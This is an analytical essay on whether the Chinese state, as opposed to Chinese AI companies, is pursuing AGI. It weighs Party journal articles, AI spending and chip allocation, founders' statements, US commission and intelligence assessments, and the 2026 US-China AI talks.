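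Writers also choose different themes for different readers. *Beyond the AI race*, Xiao's English essay for China Watch, calls on the leading countries to turn competition into cooperation. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, a survey by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) for *Qiushi*'s Chinese readers, says that China has entered the first tier of global AI and is at a critical window. These messages are compatible, since a country can compete hard and still want rules, but an analyst who read only the English essay would miss the competitive message.

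Some texts respond to particular foreign statements. In November 2026 a New York Times article predicted that China would panic about AI and restrain its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* replied that China's development was fast, steady and well guided. In September the foreign ministry had said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's term "super intelligence", as reported in CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The ministry was being courteous the day after a summit, and its remark is not evidence of a Chinese superintelligence programme.

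The *Qiushi* article is harder to interpret. It appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and the day after the meeting Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The warning about human survival could have been meant to signal to Washington that Beijing was ready to discuss the subject. Only two months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), China had dismissed American talk of AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", while its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote an essay on AI.

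But *Qiushi* is mainly a journal for Party officials, and some of them will have read the warning as guidance about what they may now say. Xi's demand for human control has also appeared repeatedly in Chinese-language articles that few foreigners read, which makes it more likely that he means it. A sincere wish to keep AI under control is compatible with wanting to build AGI first, and some American laboratories say they want both.

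## What spending, organisation and companies reveal

Analysts also study Chinese budgets, institutions and companies for signs of what the leadership has decided. Because much AI spending pays for itself, they have to look at what the recipients are allowed to buy as well as how much money they get.

### The sums and what they can buy

In January 2025 Bank of China, a large state-owned bank, promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. ChinaTalk reports that officials from the main economic ministries attended the launch, where the bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, linked large AI models to national security. He named computing centres in eight national hubs as a priority. But the promise covers loans, bonds, insurance, leasing and investment in shares, and companies can use the money for robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as chips and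 algorithms.

Bank of China has spread the money thinly. Its *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance* reports over 400 billion yuan of credit outstanding to more than 2,300 companies, an average of about 175 million yuan each, and some of that may be lending the bank would have done anyway. The bank also promised 1 trillion yuan to biomedicine in May 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026), so a pledge of that size does not by itself show that Beijing has decided to build AGI.

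Chinese banks also needed new borrowers. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms grew by 19.8 per cent in 2025, while property loans shrank. In The Standard's *Chinese banks boost loans to tech sector*, the analyst Xiaoxi Zhang attributes the shift to the property slump and government mandates.

The state's investment funds are no more specific to AGI. The third phase of the "Big Fund", set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) for the chip industry, but China needs chips for cars, phones and weapons whether or not it is pursuing AGI. The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) describes a much smaller fund for AI itself. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* reports a $138 billion venture capital fund, but that fund covers cutting-edge technology in general and will take 20 years to raise the money from local governments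 and private firms. The industry ministry's projects did carry the label *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but they were to have only 1,024 processors each. An earlier national "megaproject" in AI spent about $300 million on dozens of small studies.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, promised early in 2025 to spend more than 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years, and it seems to be on schedule. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, puts Alibaba's investment at 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, about a third of the promised total. But Alibaba rents out computing power, so it could justify most of this spending without any interest in AGI.

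The largest state plan became public in June 2026. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* cites unnamed sources who said officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, funded mostly by government debt and state money. State telecoms companies would run most of the centres, and at least 80 per cent of the technology would be Chinese. The sources stressed that details could change.

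A month later the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, put investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030 at 4 trillion yuan. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports the commission's spokesperson as saying that such investment comes mainly from companies. This figure probably overlaps with the earlier one, so adding them would be a mistake. At the same press conference the spokesperson expected about 5 trillion yuan of investment in underground pipes.

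| Programme | Average per year | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China, from 2025 | $28 billion | $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, also from 2025 |
| Alibaba, from 2025 | $17.5 billion | Amazon $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion in 2024 |
| Draft state data-centre plan, 2026–30 | $59 billion | About $725 billion by leading technology companies in 2026 |
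| All computing networks, 2026–30 | $118 billion | The same $725 billion |

BOFIT cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that in 2025 American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones. Building costs less in China and advanced chips cost more, but the gap is far too large for prices to explain. It counts against the idea that China is already trying to outspend the United States on the way to AGI, but it is much weaker evidence about what China would spend if it could buy all the chips it wanted.

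### Central planning without a known AGI project

ChinaTalk described centralisation that might change its sceptical verdict, and some of it has since happened. In April 2026 the leadership made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, together with water, power, telecommunications, pipelines and logistics. In October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines for linking the country's computing centres.

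The reasons officials give are mostly about waste. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* explains that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet their targets, often with little regard for demand or the local power grid. It says the plan gives central authorities more say over where new ones go. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* reports that Xi Jinping warned against disorderly expansion when he visited a computing hub in Inner Mongolia on 16 October.

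The government is also selling access to the pooled computing power. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a national platform with more than 200 suppliers and over 10,000 business users. A government running a crash programme would be more likely to reserve its best chips for one project. *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) reports that three government bodies are aiming for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips by 2030. Some American companies already use hundreds of thousands of chips in one cluster. The state has created a central data company, China National Data Group. An expert quoted in Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* links it to training large models, but its job is to help many organisations share data.

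Nobody has publicly documented a central Chinese state project to build AGI, though city and provincial governments support institutes that say they are pursuing it. A secret project might exist, but a large one would need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. The lack of any trace is therefore modest evidence that there is no large project.

The new network could still make such a project easier to start. Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at a state-backed laboratory in Nanjing, wrote in *Qiushi* that computing power is a matter of national security. He described tests in which training an AI model across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98 per cent as efficient as training it in one place. Liu is promoting the network, and the result may not hold for the largest models. If it does, officials could one day combine scattered commercial data centres into one training system.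 That would shorten the time between a decision to build AGI and the start of serious work, but it would not show that anyone had made that decision.

### Why governments with different aims can spend alike

Chinese spending on AI presents what economists call an identification problem. The data fit two explanations equally well, and more data of the same kind would not help distinguish between them.

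Suppose one government wants 5 million advanced chips to build AGI, and another wants 1.5 million for ordinary business. Export controls and weak factories limit each to 1 million. Both acquire 1 million, so an analyst who counts their chips will find no difference. Counting more carefully, or for another year, will not help as long as the limit stays below 1.5 million.

A government that wants AGI but lacks chips has good reasons to do much the same things as one that only wants a richer economy, so an analyst may struggle to tell the two apart by their other actions.

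| Conduct | Reason if the government wants AGI but lacks chips | Reason if it does not want AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidising domestic chip plants | To train frontier models later | To protect industry from sanctions |
| Encouraging efficient models | To get more research out of few chips | To make AI cheap for users |
| Putting AI into factories and hospitals | To earn money and collect training data | To raise productivity |
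| Supporting robotics | To let AI learn from the physical world | To make up for a shrinking workforce |

People in China propose what the third row describes. CSET found that developers in Wuhan expect AGI to emerge from exposing AI systems to the whole range of human activity in a city, with each use improving the systems further. Their work would look like diffusion to a foreign analyst.

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan describes the same conduct, arguing that American companies are preoccupied with AGI while Chinese ones compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. Moonshot AI, for example, trains a model using less precise numbers so that it needs less memory. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Chinese companies are putting AI into phones, cars and humanoid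 robots faster than most of their American rivals. Chan calls this "a fundamentally different bet" on how AI will shape the future.

His account of what Chinese companies do is convincing. It is less clear whether they are making a bet, because he also says that export controls and a lack of money make it nearly impossible for them to compete with American companies on computing power. Companies that can't enter one race will enter others, so their choice doesn't show which one they would have preferred. Efficient training would also be very useful to a company that did want AGI.

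### What would tell them apart

An analyst can learn more from how a government uses its scarcest chips than from how many it has. If it wanted AGI urgently, it would take chips from shopping apps and give them to researchers. There is little sign of this so far. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, says that serving customers uses up most of his team's computing power, whereas American laboratories put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research.

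Huawei's sales suggest much the same. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on leaked minutes of an investor meeting, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. DeepSeek is the Chinese company best known for wanting AGI, so a state that shared that aim would probably have given it higher priority. But the allocation may instead reflect need, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told the investors that his competitors needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

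China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, according to an estimate cited by ChinaTalk. That was enough for several clusters of 100,000, but companies and local governments spread the chips across many small sites and left many chips underused. China's shortage was therefore partly a failure to concentrate the chips it had. This dispersal is some of the best evidence against an early crash programme, though it happened before the state started linking its data centres.

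The other useful observation is how much a government buys when supply changes. In the invented example, if each government could buy up to 2 million chips, the one that wanted AGI would buy all 2 million and the other would stop at 1.5 million.

Beijing faced a choice like this over Nvidia's H200 chip, and held its companies back from buying it. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров* reported in June that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had received any. In May, nine types of Chinese AI chip had passed a security review that opened sensitive sectors to them. Reuters had already reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips.

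The restrictions are good evidence against urgency. After reading the Five-Year Plan, the invented analyst gave a probability of 0.12 to a sprint for AGI, 0.76 to a long-term interest in it and 0.12 to an interest only in applications. She might think there is a 0.2 probability that a sprinting government would restrict the H200, and a 0.6 probability that either of the other kinds would. Her probability of a sprint then falls to 0.04, while the other two rise to 0.83 and 0.13. The odds between those two do not change, since either kind of government would want to protect Chinese chipmakers.

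Import restrictions are weaker evidence against a sprint than they might seem. Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad, which reduced the effect of the restrictions. A government attempting a sprint could also fear that Washington would cut off supplies halfway through the project. If the analyst raised her figure from 0.2 to 0.5 for these reasons, the probability of a sprint would fall only to 0.10.

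The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad may provide a test in the opposite direction. If the United States enforces it, Chinese companies should have less computing power. The Chinese government might let the market allocate what remains by price, or it might send Chinese chips to the laboratories doing the most ambitious research, which would be hard to explain by ordinary commerce.

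### What the founders say they want

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian illustrates how loosely people in China use the term "AGI" with a Shanghai bar called the AGI Bar, whose owners joke that it is "all about bubbles". She advises anyone asking how serious China is about AGI to specify what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

Several company founders have said explicitly that they are pursuing AGI. Liang has said of DeepSeek that "our destination is AGI". Tang Jie (also written Jie Tang), a founder of Zhipu, has spoken of planning for AGI based on large models and of aiming to lead the world, and in January 2026 he described AGI as a goal that needs long and steady investment. Semafor reports that Zhipu will use the proceeds of a Chinese share listing to pursue AGI. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.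 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI his company's ultimate goal, but defines it as AI that can perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. He expects it to create the world's largest industry, because wages make up half of the world's economic output.

Other executives disagree. Robin Li of Baidu has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, thinks China should use AI for practical problems.

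Liang's most detailed remarks come from a four-hour online meeting with investors in May 2026. A purported transcript spread on the Chinese internet in July. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a translation of selected answers, warns that Liang has not confirmed the transcript. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, could not verify it either. But their sources said that Liang suspended a second round of fundraising partly because reports of his comments had annoyed him, so some of the text is probably genuine. They also report that he told investors at another point that he was pursuing AGI.

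In the translation, Liang says that DeepSeek wants each new model to be useful to DeepSeek first, so that the company can build the next one faster. He calls this the fastest route to AGI. He says DeepSeek needs AI to help build AGI, but for now the AI works only together with people. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, but doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment. The main obstacle, he says, is that models cannot yet keep learning after training, and nobody has found a method that works.

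Liang's remarks are more credible than most statements of ambition because he was speaking in private and put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the 50-billion-yuan round. Still, he was trying to persuade people to invest, and he also gained from the deal, which more than doubled his net worth on paper to about $36 billion.

Talk of self-improving AI spread well beyond DeepSeek in 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI model development, spoke at a state-backed forum in March and named "self-evolution" as the main AI trend of the coming twelve months. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code.

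In *How China Thinks About AI*, a collection of interviews (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics concludes that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier on this. His evidence is the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot and what other laboratories tell their shareholders. He adds that the Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers, who can let American companies solve the hard problems of safety and then use the results.

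Chorzempa and Chan agree more than they seem to, because Chan describes how companies use their time and chips, while Chorzempa describes what they hope for. Chan himself names Liang and Wu as exceptions. Chorzempa's evidence is mostly what companies say, and a company courting shareholders has reasons to talk this way. But MiniMax's coding figure is hard to dismiss as a boast about AGI, because the company never presented it as a step towards AGI. A company that automates much of its own research just to save money can end up close to what a more ambitious company was aiming for.

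### Two pictures of the road to AGI

American laboratories mostly expect AI to improve itself through software, by writing code and doing AI research. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that many Chinese scientists envision a loop that also involves the physical world. A model would learn from images, sound and other data as well as text, and build a "world model" that predicts the results of its actions. Robots would carry out the actions, and the results would go back into the model's training. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, describes nearly this sequence, and Wu argues that AI cannot keep improving from a fixed stock of data that people have already produced. A loop that includes robots would be much slower than one made only of software.

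Qian suggests that each country's view of AGI follows from what it already has. The United States has plenty of chips, so its companies favour a theory in which chips decide the outcome. China is short of chips but has a large robotics industry and many factories, which would be an advantage if intelligence had to come from the physical world. She thinks real conviction, government policy and the chip shortage have all shaped the Chinese view.

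If Qian is right, both sides are likely to misread each other. An American analyst might see a hall full of robots practising household tasks and classify it as manufacturing, while a Chinese analyst might mistake an American coding assistant for an office product. Qian also expects that if Beijing decided to race, it would not rush to build the kind of software system that American laboratories imagine, so analysts who look only for giant training clusters might be late to notice that decision.

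But a shortage of chips does not determine what people believe. DeepSeek is short of chips too, yet Liang's leaked remarks are close to the American theory. He calls world models irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence, according to *The DeepSeek Thesis*, and expects AI to master robotics after it has learned to improve itself. Qian acknowledges that Chinese researchers have no single agreed route and that DeepSeek shows little interest in robots. She also gives a simpler explanation for the state's support of robotics, which is that China's birth rate is low and its workforce is shrinking.

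### When a company's aim is the state's

Even if Liang sincerely wants AGI, whether the Chinese state does too depends on what officials have done to bring it about. Their power over DeepSeek does not settle the question. The Party could certainly stop him. Regulators targeted Jack Ma of Alibaba, though he had once been a favourite of the premier, Li Keqiang. But a government that allows a project it could stop may approve of it, not care about it, or simply want the economic benefits.

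Licensing is one such power. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023 but had to wait months for approval to offer it to the public. The delay suggests that officials cared more about controlling what chatbots told people than about speed. It is weak evidence about AGI, because a company can continue to train models while it waits for permission to release one.

Travel restrictions would be a little more informative. Officials who stopped a laboratory's researchers from going abroad would presumably think the researchers knew something worth protecting. But a state might also restrict battery engineers, so an analyst would still not know whether it valued the researchers for AGI or for exports.

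The Chinese state's stake in DeepSeek is small but reportedly carries unusual rights. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put in 1 billion of the 50 billion yuan raised, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). TechCentral.ie says the fund had originally intended to lead the round. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* cites a report from The Information, which Reuters could not verify, that the fund was the only outside investor to get voting rights and to avoid a five-year ban on selling. At a valuation of about $50 billion, the fund's $150 million would buy roughly 0.3 per cent of the company, too little to outvote anyone. The stake may let officials see what DeepSeek is doing, but Liang still decides what the company does.

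According to the transcript, Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", which proved wrong within weeks if the fund's investment counts as government money. ChinaTalk reads the remark as assuring investors that he would manage their money carefully. Liang has had access to leaders since January 2025, when the premier, Li Qiang, invited him to comment on a draft of the government's annual report. If Liang argued for AGI there, his argument had no visible effect on the report, which promoted AI applications, phones and computers.

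Liang was also using his hedge fund's profits to pursue AGI before the state paid him much attention. The Information reports that alarm at Anthropic's Mythos model finally led him to seek outside investors. On this evidence, the aim is his own, and the state tolerates it and has recently bought a small stake in his company. An analyst in Beijing should be just as careful not to assume that OpenAI's plans are the White House's.

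A company's aim becomes the state's when officials give up something else to advance it. They might make Huawei supply DeepSeek ahead of better-paying customers, merge the research teams of rival companies, or order DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to stop publishing his models, which he has said he wants to keep open. Any of these could happen without a change in what Liang says about AGI.

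## What governments have concluded about each other

American government bodies have studied China's plans, budgets and chips, and have published some of their conclusions. These conclusions often mix what China can do, what its leaders have decided, and guesses about one based on the other. China publishes less about how it judges the United States, though American agencies have described some of what they think the Chinese government believes.

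### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made its top recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) proposes that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposes that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating so that the project receives national priority.

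The commissioners found that China was having "mixed success" in building its capability. The United States and its partners led in advanced chips, and the United States led in total compute and in AI models. Each country had some advantages in data. The commissioners thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips by itself, at least with current technology.

On intention, they wrote that the Communist Party wanted China to lead the world in science and technology, to stop depending on foreigners for "chokepoint" technologies, and to be better prepared for a conflict over Taiwan. For AI, they cited the 2017 plan to lead the field by 2030 and the "AI+" policy of spreading AI through the economy. They also listed military uses such as autonomous vehicles, data processing and decision-making, but a state could want all of these things without trying to build AGI.

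The commissioners also recalled Project 596, the national effort that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. The project is a reasonable precedent for thinking that China could organise a crash programme, but it is not evidence that China has chosen to.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page annual report for supporting evidence. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely asked why, if Helberg had solid evidence, the commission had left it out, but he did not claim that China was not racing.

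Lovely also compared the 2017 plan's target for China's AI industry, which he put at about $190 billion in 2030, with a market forecast of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. Because the target was only about a quarter above the forecast for China, he took it as a sign of ordinary industrial ambition. This comparison is a fair answer to anyone who quotes "lead the world by 2030" as if it meant superintelligence. It is weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, because officials set the target five years before ChatGPT and a sales figure would not reveal a research project.

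He also found technical errors, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. The most important error for an assessor is in the definition of AGI. In a single sentence, the commissioners defined it both as AI "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These thresholds are very different, and an analyst who did not know which one applied could not judge how close China was to it.

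Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, gave a better defence of the recommendation in an interview with Axios (2025). He said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. Helberg similarly told Reuters that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power. On this view, the United States should race even if China has not decided to, because the advantage of being first is so large.

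That avoids Helberg's problem with evidence, but it works only if the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, it matters a great deal whether China is already racing and whether an American Manhattan Project would lead it to start.

*Two Loops*, a later paper from the USCC's own research working group, gives a rather different account of China's strategy. Published in March 2026, it argued that China was building an advantage by using AI in its factories and collecting the resulting data. Cheap open models reduce the computing power needed for this, so the paper warned that even successful controls on training compute might not stop it. If the paper is right, China could become formidable in AI without running the race that Helberg described.

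### The annual threat assessments

In their unclassified *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2025), the US intelligence agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to overtake the United States in global AI influence by 2030. Under the agencies' standards, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95 to 99 per cent.

The agencies were nearly sure that a strategy existed and that its goal was influence. China might gain that influence by supplying cheap models to most of the world while an American company built AGI. With invented figures, if the probability that the strategy exists is 0.97, and the probability that such a strategy includes a state effort to build AGI is 0.3, the probability of both is about 0.29. A reader who applied "almost certainly" to the AGI effort as well would more than triple that figure.

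A year later, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and wrote, this time without a likelihood term, that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030".

| Year | Claim | Kind of claim | Likelihood given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | China has a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 | Intention | Almost certainly |
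| 2025 | Its armed forces plan to use language models for deception and fake news | Intention | Probably |
| 2025 | Its companies lead the world in voice and image recognition | Capability | None |
| 2025 | It will have trouble making good 7-nanometre chips in volume without the most advanced machines | Capability | None |
| 2026 | It is the most capable competitor in AI | Capability | None |
| 2026 | It aims to become the global AI leader by 2030 | Intention | None |
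| 2026 | It is spreading AI at scale at home and abroad | Conduct | None |
| 2026 | America's lead is driving other powers to build their own AI industries | Inference about motive | None |

The unhedged "aims" could mean that the agencies had become more certain, or it could reflect looser drafting. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the agencies increasingly describe AI in strategic as well as technical terms, and much of the 2026 passage is a general introduction to the subject. The agencies may have seen no need to hedge because China has published its ambition to lead in AI by 2030. But they did not explain how they inferred what China's leaders actually plan from that declared aim.

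Neither AI passage mentions AGI. This may be because the agencies concentrate on threats in the coming year, though in 2026 they also forecast how many missiles could strike the United States in 2035. They may have written more in classified versions. They could have treated AGI as they treated quantum computing, where they identified an important threshold, a quantum computer able to break current encryption, and noted that no country had reached it.

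The agencies were much more careful about Taiwan. In 2026 they assessed that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and had no fixed timeline for unification. Separately, they judged that China's armed forces were probably making steady but uneven progress on capabilities for seizing the island. They also wrote that before the 2026 war Iran had space rockets from which it could develop an intercontinental missile by 2035, "should Tehran decide to do so". The AI passages contain no sentence of this kind about China, although a policymaker deciding whether to race would need one.

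The Pentagon's report on China's armed forces focuses more on what China is doing. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the report describes how China continued to invest in AI for uncrewed systems, surveillance and reconnaissance in 2024. An analyst would expect these ordinary military uses whether or not China wanted AGI.

### What Congress told the Pentagon to find out

Thirteen months after the commission asked for a programme, Congress required the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The requirement is in section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a similar body, called the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) in July 2025.

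AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text, which gives the committee six tasks. One is to assess how America's adversaries might use AI in future, "including any pursuit or development by such adversaries of artificial general intelligence". The word "any" leaves open whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, so the wording is more careful than Helberg's claim. "Pursuit or development" also allows the committee to report that a state wants AGI but has made little progress towards it.

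Another task is to forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI. Congress's list includes frontier models, world models, software agents, chips modelled on the brain, and ideas from cognitive science. The list is sensible for studying China, where some scientists expect AGI to come through robots or brain-inspired systems.

But Congress did not define AGI in the section. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) borrowed a definition from IBM to explain the bill. The committee will have to choose its own definition, and a low threshold would make it much easier to find that China is pursuing AGI.

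All the members named in the act come from the Defense Department and the armed forces. They include the under secretary for intelligence, but the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau have no seat of their own. That may matter because the State Department's analysts distinguished most clearly between Iraq's wishes and its programme in 2002. The committee must also develop ways to defend against an adversary's AGI, so it will assess the threat and plan the response at the same time.

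The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The report must address whether a rival is pursuing AGI, though officials may put the most useful findings in a classified annex.

### Whether the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of two states racing to superintelligence is largely an American construction. The official documents give this view considerable support. The commission recommended a race without showing that one was under way, and the intelligence agencies described a Chinese bid for leadership in AI without mentioning AGI. Lovely wrote in 2024 that only one superpower had a government commission publicly calling for a militarised race to superintelligence.

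The story has also spread beyond government. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, wrote that China and the United States both "almost certainly" see leadership in the race to AGI as critical to their national security. It used the agencies' strongest likelihood term for a claim that the agencies had not made in their own passages on AI. It also assumed that the race exists and estimated only how important each side considers leading it. From this the company predicted more Chinese economic espionage. That would be a safe prediction even without AGI, since the agencies reported in 2025 that as many as 80 per cent of American economic espionage cases, as of 2021, involved Chinese entities.

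A critic of Ó hÉigeartaigh can concede that Americans wrote most of the story of a race to AGI and still think it has become truer. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a commitment to explore pathways to AGI. The founders of several leading Chinese laboratories say they are pursuing it, and a state fund has bought a small stake in DeepSeek. A government that had secretly decided to race might leave much the same public record as one that had not, at least for a while. And if China could organise a project within a year or two of deciding on one, the United States might not want to wait for proof of that decision.

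This reply refutes the claim that China has no interest in AGI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument doesn't need that claim. It concerns a race between *states*, and one exploratory sentence in a plan, a tiny stake and some ambitious founders are far from enough to show one. The point about waiting for proof is better, but it supports precautions against something China might do, whereas Helberg said China was already doing it.

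### How Beijing reads Washington

China's intelligence services publish no equivalent of the American annual threat assessment, so foreigners have to rely on officials' essays, spokespeople and state media, or on American agencies' judgments of what China believes. In 2025 those agencies described Beijing as "deeply suspicious of U.S. intentions" and wrote that it saw American measures as a concerted effort, with allies, to contain China's rise and undermine Party rule. They repeated most of this in 2026.

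Washington and Beijing interpret American export controls very differently. In 2025 ODNI described the controls as narrowly tailored to national security concerns, a few pages after reporting that Beijing saw a campaign of containment. An analyst in Beijing would have trouble telling from the controls alone which explanation is right, because the United States would restrict the best chips whether it wanted only to keep advanced AI from China's armed forces or to hold back China's whole economy. Washington's decision to allow sales of the H200 is some evidence against containment. The November 2026 rule on rented chips points somewhat the other way, although Washington might have issued it only to stop Chinese companies from getting round the existing controls.

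China has acted on the more pessimistic interpretation. The USCC reports that in March 2023 the State Council said foreign competition and "containment" required faster progress towards self-reliance in technology. The commissioners thought that the controls and China's own ambitions in AI had sped up the development of its chip industry. American agencies then listed self-reliance among China's aims, alongside surpassing the United States. Each government was therefore treating some conduct it had helped to cause as evidence of the other's intentions.

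The agencies recognised this problem in space and missile defence. In 2026 they wrote that better American satellites would "pose a security dilemma" for competitors and probably encourage them to build new weapons. They also judged that Chinese officials probably feared that Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, would make Washington more willing to use force in a crisis. On AI, they wrote that America's lead was driving other powers to build their own industries, but they did not ask how Chinese officials might see the American effort.

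American companies' statements about AGI add to the confusion. A DeepSeek researcher has applied the comparison with Hitler and the atomic bomb to Anthropic. Chinese analysts could repeat the Allies' mistake about Germany if they mistook an American laboratory's plans for those of the White House.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also wrote an essay on AI in September 2026. His ministry is China's main civilian intelligence service, but a minister may publish an essay for reasons other than reporting his analysts' views. China was already dismissing American warnings about AI as "fearmongering", and officials in Beijing could easily distrust Amodei's proposed slowdown too, because it would leave the United States ahead even if he was sincere.

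The White House accord of 29 September can also be read in two ways. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the companies gave up little by signing. A government that meant to restrain its laboratories might begin with such an accord, but so might one that wanted to calm the public while the laboratories carried on. Observers in Beijing would learn much more about American intentions if an auditor forced a company to stop a profitable training run.

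### Whether Washington wants AGI itself

An analyst in Beijing who applied the tests that Americans apply to China would find a similar gap between companies and the state. The 2024 commission is advisory, so its recommendation binds the president no more than an essay in a Party journal binds Xi. In the 2026 defence act, Congress planned for the possibility that somebody builds AGI when it told the Pentagon to prepare a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems that "approach or achieve" it.

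The Pentagon mostly acts as a customer for AI. DefenseScoop reports that the department planned to add xAI's Grok models to GenAI.mil, its internal AI service, from early 2026, for use by all military and civilian staff. American sceptics would call this diffusion if the Chinese government did it. US intelligence agencies wrote in 2026 that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that people must keep control of the machines. Both statements are compatible with a government that wants AGI, and with one that wants only to stay ahead of China in whatever AI turns out to be.

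On this evidence, the US government wants to lead in AI and to use what its companies make, and it has left the pursuit of AGI mainly to them. But the lack of a state project is weaker evidence of American intentions than it would be of Chinese ones. American laboratories have far more money and chips, so a president who badly wanted AGI might see no reason to start one. If Congress funded the long-term contracts that Kuiken had in mind, that would be better evidence, because it would commit public money to AGI in particular.

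### The talks of September and November 2026

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Reuters reported that China's statement called it an AI dialogue. The different names are weak evidence that the two governments have different aims, since Trump had told his agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and the next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

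These announcements show that both governments think some AI risks are worth discussing with a rival, but they are poor evidence of what either plans to build. A government can warn another that a system has escaped its control without explaining why it built the system, and two governments can agree on guardrails whether or not they are racing. Verifiable figures for each side's largest training runs would have been much more useful to an assessor.

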